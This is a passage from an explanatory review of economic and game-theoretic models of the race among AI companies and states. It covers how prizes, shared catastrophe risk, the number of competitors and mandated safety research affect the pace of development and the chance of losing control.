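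A wider gap could also do harm if it turns a close rival into the kind of laggard Stafford and colleagues warn about. They note that outsiders could make such a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they caution against treating this as general advice, since reducing enmity may work better than either. *The IAEA Solution* gives another reason not to seek the widest possible gap. In its model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of pre-eminence are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The laggard's threat to resume racing keeps the leader to the bargain, and that threat is presumably weak if the laggard is too far behind.

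Finally, the lead may not last. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the export controls. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao expect demand for affordable AI services to speed the shift to domestic chips, although the same article cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. A leader can pause if it expects to keep its advantage, but if it expects to lose it soon, it has a reason to deploy while it is still ahead.

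## Separating the shared risk from the contest for the prize

The risk externality and the contest for the prize both push competitors to go too fast, and the models so far combine the two. But the two problems call for different remedies. Making companies responsible for the harm they risk would address the externality, while dividing the prize more equally would weaken the contest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two in a model of three companies.

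### Computing power, safety knowledge and danger

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a share x of its computing power to research on stronger models, and "AI use" here means that share. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

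Research has diminishing returns, so a company needs four times the computing power to double its pace of research. But better models speed up research, and computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. A company that slows down therefore reaches the later stages with more computing power. Cutting x from 50 to 25 per cent extends the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. Extending it to 69 months requires cutting x to 0.06 per cent.

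The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State risk comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up with time. Step risk comes from creating a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and reduces both risks from then on. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by 64%.

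The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over the whole takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a 75 per cent chance.

### The value of a month

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. Gan combines the two effects in the "value of a month", V, which is the fall in cumulative hazard when companies cut research just enough to finish one month later.

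At a research share of 50 per cent, the extra safety knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 and the longer exposure adds about 0.026. V is therefore about 0.08, or 8.3 per cent a month in Gan's more exact figures. If all three companies took one more month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. V is much smaller when companies are going slowly, because safety research has already removed most of the danger that delay could reduce.

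If safety research achieved nothing, V would be negative at every speed in this calibration. Delay would only prolong the danger, so even companies that cooperated perfectly would have no reason to slow down. The case for delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

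### A contest over arrival dates

If no catastrophe happens, each company has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. In the baseline Π is 3B, so with three companies the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. That fraction is written π. A company that finishes at date T wins the prize with probability

e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all companies)

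Economists call this a logit contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same form for their two states, with scores in place of arrival dates. The parameter κ corresponds to their decisiveness m, so when it is zero the prize is a lottery. In the baseline κ is 0.075, and a company that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews how the formula can arise from adding a certain kind of random noise to each contestant's effort.

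The odds of winning this contest depend only on the gap between arrival dates, so a month's lead improves them equally in a short race and a long one. In other models, the odds depend on the ratio of the contestants' efforts. One example is *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), where racers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that the formula used to convert effort into odds of winning can determine whether restraint is possible. Suppose two contestants both make no effort and have equal chances. If the odds depend on the ratio of efforts, the slightest effort by one contestant turns an even chance into certain victory, so restraint cannot last. If the odds depend on the difference, a slight effort brings only a slight gain, and both contestants may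 prefer to do nothing. Under Gan's formula, companies can similarly go slowly when κ is low.

### Three stopping rules

Suppose one of three evenly matched companies could finish a month sooner. Its chance of winning the prize would rise by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, from 33.3 to 35 per cent. If the company survives, it expects to be worth 2B, which is B from its own business plus a third of the 3B prize. The extra 1.7 percentage points raise that by 2.5 per cent. Being paid a month sooner adds the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25 per cent, so the total gain from speed is 2.75 per cent.

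Against this gain, the company weighs the danger to itself. Its own research creates a third of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month sooner adds V/3 to the cumulative hazard. A catastrophe would destroy the other two companies' businesses as well, but the company does not count their losses. It keeps speeding up until V/3 equals 2.75 per cent, which means that V is 8.25 per cent. With N companies, the condition is

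V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the rule for a race, and two changes give the other rules:

race: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.25% a month

no contest: V = Nr = 0.75% a month

common rule: V = r = 0.25% a month

Without a contest, κ is zero and the only gain from finishing early is being paid sooner. Each company still counts only a third of the harm. Under a common rule, all three companies use the same research share, the one that maximises their joint payoff. Finishing sooner then doesn't change any company's chance of winning, and the companies count the harm to all three.

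Each percentage is the smallest fall in cumulative hazard for which the companies would accept another month of delay. This minimum is 33 times as large when the companies race as it is under a common rule.

### How fast the companies go

The table adds a fourth case, in which the companies still compete for the prize but each counts all the harm its own research might do. The takeoff period in that row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

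| | Hurdle (V) | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, all harm counted | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

All the rows are results of the model except the last, which is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals, and then chose κ so that three companies would race at that speed.

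Every company would be better off under the common rule than in the race. Waiting another 51 months lowers the present value of its business and its share of the prize by 12 per cent, but raises its chance of surviving to enjoy them from 25 to 94 per cent, so its expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the companies would still not follow the rule voluntarily.

The common rule differs slightly from the planner's choice because it leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe or gain from having advanced AI sooner. Counting the people who would die while waiting, at the 2.5 per cent a year in Bostrom's example, would add about 0.2 percentage points to the loss from a month's delay. The hurdle would then be about 0.46 per cent, which is between the values in the first two rows and still far below the racing hurdle.

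A takeoff period of almost six years would also give outside rivals plenty of time to catch up. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the risk falls only to 47 per cent.

### Why the order of removal matters

Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, so the contest seems to explain 91 per cent of the gap. If the companies first count all the harm from their research, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. Gan also reports the contest's average share across the two orders, 65 per cent.

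The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm gives every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Relative to the common rule, ignoring harm to others multiplies the hurdle by 3 and the contest multiplies it by another 11, for a combined factor of 33.

The same interaction appears in percentage points. The race raises the hurdle by 8 points, from 0.25 to 8.25 per cent. Ignoring harm to others would add 0.5 points alone, and the contest would add 2.5. The other 5 points arise only when both are present. Gan's figure of 94 per cent for the contest's share of the increase includes all 5 of these points.

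A policy that removed either force could therefore greatly reduce the risk. Ending the contest would lower it by 63 points, and making companies count all the harm would lower it by 42. These reductions add up to 105 points, but the risk can fall by only 69, so whichever policy came second would appear to achieve much less than it would have alone.

### If catastrophe is less likely

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent risk at full speed. A month of delay removes less hazard in this case, and V at a research share of 50 per cent is only 1.7 per cent. A common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is the first change made and 20 per cent if it is the second, an average of 44 per cent. The racing hurdle is now 6.9 times the one under a common rule. Ignoring harm to others still multiplies the hurdle by 3, but the contest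 multiplies it by only 2.3.

The contest matters less here because Gan chooses κ again so that the companies still put half of their computing power into research. There is less danger to deter them, so a weaker incentive to compete is enough to produce that share. The new κ is about 0.01, which means that a year's lead improves a company's odds against a rival by a factor of only 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. If κ had stayed at 0.075, the companies would have put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the highest share the model allows.

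This method measures the strength of the contest as what remains of an assumed speed after removing the effects of discounting and ignored harm. It would therefore also count other reasons to hurry, such as revenue from better models or a belief that the danger is small, as a desire to win the prize. For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the assumed discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At 12 per cent, which may be closer to what investors expect from a risky company, the contest's factor in the baseline would fall from 11 to 2.75, slightly less than the factor of 3 for ignored harm.

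When the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and ignored harm alone would push research above 50 per cent, so the contest isn't needed to explain it. Jones cites researchers' median estimates of existential risk of 5 and 10 per cent, both below this limit. Gan argues that the risk in the model should be higher than such estimates, because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff happening.

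### Requiring more safety work

If a regulator made every company devote more computing power to safety research, the companies would respond by going faster. With the extra safety knowledge, a month of delay would reduce the hazard by less, so they would have less reason to delay.

| Required safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
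| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Under Gan's formulas, a 25 per cent requirement would reduce the risk to about 46 per cent if the companies kept research at 50 per cent. But they speed up, which undoes about a quarter of that improvement. More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yields 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 per cent, but the companies raise their research share to 61 per cent and the risk ends up at 66 per cent.

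This is a milder form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found. The companies in Gan's model are already racing and can speed up only somewhat, so requiring more safety work still helps.

In the last row of the table, research and safety use all the computing power, leaving none for customers. The companies accept this because the model leaves revenue from customers out of their payoffs. A real company would presumably speed up less, since it needs the income. Leaving out revenue is also why Gan has to fix the amount of safety work. If the companies could choose it, they would move the customers' computing power into safety research without lowering their own payoffs.

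The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for both safety and customers, for example 25 and 70 per cent, which would leave only 5 per cent for research on stronger models. In Gan's model, the takeoff period would then last about 33 months and the risk would be about 12 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent under the safety requirement alone. Most of the combined rule's benefit therefore comes from the limit on speed.

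### What the calibration assumes

The main inputs come from three places:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period and risk at full speed | 18 months, 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk after a 12-month pause for safety research | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy |
| Research share in the race | 50% | Assumed |
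| Prize as a share of the industry's value (π) | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumed |
| Productivity of safety research | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% risk |
| Sensitivity of the contest (κ) | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

The AI Futures Project gives its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. Its 40 per cent is the risk if outside assessors limit the danger each company may create. Gan instead uses this figure as the risk under a pause, and that choice determines how productive safety research is in the model.

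*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) collects some figures on the research share. OpenAI put about three quarters of its spending on computing power into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 73 per cent went to uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, though this includes free users and internal use. The exact share makes little difference to the split between the two forces. With a research share of 25 or 75 per cent instead of 50, removing the contest first still closes 90 to 92 per cent of the gap.

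The size of the prize has more influence on speed. The assumed research share determines only the product of κ and π, so a large prize with weak rewards for speed would fit that share as well as a small prize with strong rewards. If κ stays at 0.075 and the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the companies use 8.4 per cent of their computing power for research and the risk is 49 per cent. In that case, removing the contest first closes 86 per cent of the gap.

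The calibration fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a takeoff period of 9 months, V rises until the research share reaches 16 per cent and then declines. At 50 per cent, a company could do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by racing at the maximum, so no value of κ makes 50 per cent an equilibrium. This is a serious limitation, because the median forecasts of the takeoff period that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, the companies race at the 95 per cent maximum in the short cases, and removing the contest first still closes about 91 per cent of the gap.

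The fit also fails if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from models in use. In either case, delay does too little good for the companies to settle at a research share of 50 per cent. If safety research is half as productive as in the baseline and κ is unchanged, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three companies choose the same share.

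## The number of competitors and their resources

Gan's model has three companies, but a government could change the real number by blocking a merger, licensing developers or funding its own laboratory. Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Adding competitors can encourage care because a little extra speed is less likely to decide who wins. But each competitor may also control a smaller part of the danger, and so have less reason to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually raise the risk. In one model by Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, competitors beyond the second reduce recklessness, but in another, which he wrote with two co-authors, they increase it.

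### Dividing scarce resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

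A small model made up for illustration gives the same results, though it need not match theirs in detail. N firms own equal parts of the pool. Each puts a fraction p of its resources into speed, and if it reaches AGI first, its system causes a disaster with probability p. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. If the whole pool went into speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of K per year. Firms discount the future at a rate r. When all of them choose the same p, each firm's expected payoff is

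Kp/(r + Kp) × ((1 − p)/N − p)

The fraction on the left is the discount for having to wait. The bracket is what reaching AGI is worth to a firm, its chance of a safe victory minus the chance of disaster. No firm gains by changing its own p when

(1 − 1/N)(1 − p) + (r/K)(1 − 4p)/p = 2p

The right-hand side is the harm from the extra danger that a little more speed creates. The first term on the left is the gain from better odds of winning, and the second is the effect of AGI arriving sooner. With more firms, 1 − 1/N is larger, so p has to be larger too.

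The table uses a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. If all resources went into speed, AGI would take ten years on average with the small pool and one year with the large pool.

| Number of firms | Disaster risk, small pool | Disaster risk, large pool | Value of reaching AGI, large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 12% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 26% | 27% | −0.08 |
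| 10 | 27% | 30% | −0.23 |

### Why firms join a race they expect to lose from

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race to reach AGI even though they expect to lose from it. Below that size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI.

In the small model, the critical size is three firms. With four firms and the large pool, each has an 18 per cent chance of a safe victory and a 27 per cent chance of dying in a disaster. A firm that gave up would do worse, because it would still face a risk of about 27 per cent from its rivals' systems and would have no chance of the prize. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it was racing, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

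The number of firms above which the race becomes a losing gamble depends on how bad the disaster is. In the small model, it is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from disaster. If the loss is half the prize, the race is a losing gamble with more than four firms. If the loss is far larger than the prize, three firms are enough. Two firms always expect to gain, because a greater loss also makes them more careful.

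UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A firm above the critical size would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, but not from slowing down alone. But the same is true in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both players may expect to gain from the race, so one can't tell from calls for regulation whether the industry has passed the critical size.

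### When extra resources make the race safer

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on risk reverses at the critical size.

In the small model, this happens because extra resources make the timing of AGI matter less to the firms. When there are few firms, AGI is a good gamble, and they favour speed because they are impatient to get it. Extra resources shorten the wait, so the firms put a larger share into safety. When there are many firms, AGI is a bad gamble, and they hold back on speed to postpone it. Extra resources reduce the time they can gain by postponing it, so they hold back less. Multiplying every firm's resources by ten lowers the risk from 24 to 21 per cent with two firms and raises it from 27 to 30 per cent with ten.

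Limits on computing power may therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Subsidies would increase the risk if the industry were still crowded.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitments and a cautious public project can sometimes help. If one company can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this response depends on the number of companies. When one of N companies slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each company's own business. This condition always holds with two companies. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times the business, and with four, more than 8 times. If the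 prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

A public project adds a competitor, but one that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. These benefits presumably require the government to stay cautious even when its project falls behind.

### When the danger is an unknown threshold

Polborn's own model, in which the player who values winning most determines everyone's AI use, gives a different answer because it assumes that AI use triggers a catastrophe only if it reaches an unknown threshold. The survival probability S is the chance that the highest AI use stays below that threshold. Polborn compares this to early nuclear weapons. A test either would or would not ignite the atmosphere, and the only uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Sometimes they didn't, as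 when an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated because they had thought one of its ingredients was almost inert.

With a prize of π and a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, a player's expected payoff is

S × (chance of winning) × π − (1 − S)

When all N players use the same amount of AI, none wants to use slightly more if

(N − 1)/N² × mπ/(1 + π/N) ≤ the percentage fall in S from 1 per cent more AI use

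where m is again the decisiveness of the contest and π is the highest prize. If the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to AI use, and A stands for the left-hand side, the risk in the safest equilibrium is A/(1 + A). With a prize of 0.1, a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of players | Risk, m = 3 | Risk, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
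| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The race is most dangerous with two players, and each extra player makes it safer. With N players, the gain from speed is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 1/4 with two players to 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four. But a player loses just as much by dying, however many rivals would die too.

In the small model of firms with a shared pool, the gain from speed falls in the same way. But a firm's carelessness causes a disaster only if that firm reaches AGI first, and its chance of being first falls from 1/2 with two firms to 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four. This chance falls faster than the gain from speed, so firms become more reckless. In Polborn's model, a player who uses more AI than the others endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so it bears the full danger of its extra AI use however many rivals it has.

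Polborn proves that two players are the worst case if π, the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe, is at most 1. A player with a π of 1 would accept a coin flip between the prize and a catastrophe, a gamble almost nobody would take. With larger prizes, the worst number of players rises slowly, and it is four when the prize is worth ten times the loss.

The result also assumes that the highest prize stays the same as players are added, but a larger field is more likely to include someone reckless. Suppose each player's prize is a random number between 0 and 0.2. The highest prize then averages 0.13 with two players, 0.15 with three and 0.18 with ten. Putting these averages into the formula with m = 30 gives a risk of 48 per cent with two players, 49 per cent with three and 33 per cent with ten. Adding a third player therefore no longer reduces the risk, though a much larger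 field is still safer.

The table shows only the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone uses AI to the maximum. Polborn notes Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but this may be harder in a large group, where a single player who uses more AI can lead the rest to do the same.

### Laboratories that bring their own computing power

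In Gan's model, a new laboratory brings its own computing power and takes none from the others. In the main version, adding a laboratory doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed, so each laboratory creates a smaller share of it. In the other version, each laboratory creates as much danger as before, so a new one increases the total.

The table shows how the racing hurdle changes with the number of laboratories. The racing hurdle is the fall in cumulative hazard needed to justify another month of delay. The research shares and risks in the last two columns are interpolated from Gan's results, except in the row for three laboratories.

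| Labs | Hurdle, total danger fixed | Research share | Risk | Hurdle, each lab's danger fixed | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% | 34% | 87% |

When the total danger is fixed, each new laboratory raises the hurdle because every laboratory then takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. With four laboratories, research reaches the 95 per cent maximum, so adding a fifth does not change the risk.

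When each laboratory's own danger is fixed, a new rival doesn't change how much of the danger the others take into account. As the number of laboratories rises above three, each one slows down because its chance of winning falls, much as players in Polborn's model do when others join. But the risk keeps rising, because five fairly careful laboratories create more danger than three less careful ones. In Polborn's model, an extra player at the same level of AI use adds no danger, so greater care by each player lowers the risk for everyone.

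### What a new competitor changes

The answers depend on where a new competitor's resources come from and how much danger it adds:

| Model | Resources of a new competitor | Danger it adds at the same speed | Effect on each competitor's recklessness | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (fixed pool) | Taken from the others | Risk depends on how firms divide the pool | Rises | Rises |
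| Gan, total danger fixed | Its own | None | Rises | Rises |
| Gan, each lab's danger fixed | Its own | As much as any other lab | Falls beyond three | Rises |
| Polborn, prize of at most 1 | Not in the model | None | Falls beyond two | Falls beyond two |

Real laboratories are probably somewhere between these cases. Advanced chips are scarce, so a new laboratory partly takes computing power from existing ones. Over several years, though, its investors may also pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have made.

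The danger a new laboratory adds depends on what would cause a catastrophe. If laboratories train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that makes one system uncontrollable at a certain capability would probably affect the others too. In that case, which resembles Polborn's threshold, another laboratory at the same level would add little danger. If a catastrophe is more likely to come from a separate mistake, such as a badly run test or a stolen model, each laboratory adds its own danger.

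In these models, a single developer would take the least risk, but having fewer competitors does not always reduce the risk. A merger that cut the number of developers from three to two would lower the risk from 75 per cent to about 55 per cent in Gan's model. In Polborn's model, with a prize of 0.1 and m = 30, the same merger would raise the risk from 39 to 42 per cent.

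## Whether greater danger slows the race

In most of the models so far, rivals hold back because a catastrophe would harm them too, so a worse catastrophe should make them hold back more. Tan (2025, revised 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it does not, because each rival suffers the same loss no matter who causes the catastrophe. Other models imply that enough danger makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. The disagreement depends mostly on what each side expects to happen if a rival holds back.

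### Tan's cancellation argument

In Tan's model, two rivals can each deploy AGI at any moment, at a cost of I. The system is aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. An aligned system is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. A misaligned system costs both rivals D. Their payoffs at the moment of deployment are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

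The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds

preemption threshold = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which does not contain D. But leading can be better than following and still be a bad gamble. The leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds

survival threshold = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

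Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each rival would deploy to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

The table uses made-up values: a deployment cost of 1, an 80 per cent chance of alignment and a follower who gets nothing. The last two columns give the payoffs when AGI is worth 4.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
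|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.2 | −2 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | −1.8 | −4 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | −5.8 | −8 |

The leader does better than the follower by 2.2 in every row. A larger D raises the survival threshold but not the preemption threshold, so the suicide region widens. Tan's planner, who counts both rivals' losses, would wait even longer, and at D = 20 would deploy only if AGI were worth at least 11.25.

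Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state that does not strike gets 0, so the threshold for striking is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. The survival threshold in a winner-takes-all AI race has the same formula. Deterrence works in the nuclear case because Tan assumes that a state that waits will survive, whereas in the AI case he assumes that a rival that waits must live with the other's system.

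Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to measures such as liability or sharing the prize. He also considers his model consistent with the United States and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. This is weak evidence, because the two countries could also have sped up if the expected value of AGI rose or if their leaders did not believe the warnings.

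### Models in which restraint can be an equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is still a common starting point for describing the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot version between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to the idea of an arms race because going fast is not clearly in an actor's own interest.

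In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. They have equal chances if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

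With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, one country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| Accelerate | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

Accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first, and that improvement is worth 1.6 whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating also brings the cost c. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

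c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

which is 1.6 here. If the rival accelerates, both countries pay c anyway. The cost cancels as it does in Tan's model, and accelerating is better by 1.6 however large c is. A cost below 1.6 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one makes it a coordination game in which mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

This result assumes that one reckless country creates the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater if both accelerated. If the added danger from the second country's acceleration lowered that country's payoff by more than 1.6, it would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

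They also let the countries invest in repeated rounds until one develops AGI. Each round brings ordinary economic returns as well as a chance of AGI, which can make restraint harder. Suppose the countries choose one pace for the whole race, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and accelerating alone earns 0.1 more per round than mutual restraint. The cost needed for restraint then rises from 1.6 to 2.5.

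*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, gives the threshold as a probability. It replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails "unless your P(doom) is well north of 50%". A side that builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability q, which costs both sides D. A safe victory is worth W, a safe defeat is worth −W, and if nobody builds, both get 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

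q > W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. If the rival builds, the expected loss from doom is again the same whether or not one builds too, so building is the best response unless doom is certain.

Above the threshold, restraint still takes trust, as in any coordination game. In the essay's game, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability of at least (1 − q)W/(qD). If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a side that puts q at exactly 10 per cent must be certain that its rival will hold back, while a side that puts q at 20 per cent needs to be only 44 per cent sure. The essay points out that the threshold for q does not depend on how bad defeat would be, but the trust required does. If defeat were twice as bad,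 a side that put q at 20 per cent would have to be 55 per cent sure of its rival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that enough danger can make a state pause even if its rival races. Each state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, with a 15 per cent risk if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Leads and precautions affect the chance of winning through the same formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with decisiveness m. If s is the safety of a state that races, here 0.85, a state should pause when

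rival pauses: C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−m(1 − s))) × P(lose) − 1

rival races: C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^(m(1 − s)) − 1) × P(lose) − 1

where P(lose) is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. With a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and m = 10, these conditions give the following equilibria:

| Lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
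| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The loss does not fully cancel in this model because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. If two evenly matched states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, it still wins 18 per cent of the time, so the risk falls to 12.3 per cent. Because pausing removes only 2.7 percentage points of risk, a catastrophe has to be very bad to justify it. Against a rival that pauses, racing raises the risk from zero to 12.3 per cent, so a much smaller C is enough to deter a state from racing.

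The thresholds also fall if the race is less decisive or the prize is smaller. For level states, halving m to 5 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing W to 0.7 with m still at 10 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

### When the shared loss cancels

The loss from catastrophe affects an actor's choice only through the difference that the choice makes to its probability:

expected loss due to deploying = (risk if it deploys − risk if it holds back) × D

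This loss is zero only if the two risks are equal. Tan's model makes them equal by assuming that the rival will deploy an equally safe system if the actor does not. With other assumptions, a larger catastrophe can either slow the race or speed it up:

| If the actor holds back | Risk if it deploys | Risk if it holds back | Effect of a larger D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an equally safe system | 20% | 20% | None |
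| The rival deploys a less safe system | 20% | 30% | More reason to deploy |
| The rival deploys a safer system | 30% | 20% | Less reason to deploy |
| Nobody deploys | 20% | 0% | Much less reason to deploy |

The second row shows what Tan calls the "saviour premium". An actor that considers itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy, worth D times the difference in safety. With D = 5 and the risks in that row, the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies, such as Elon Musk's account of founding xAI to counter misaligned competitors. Two rivals may both reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one.

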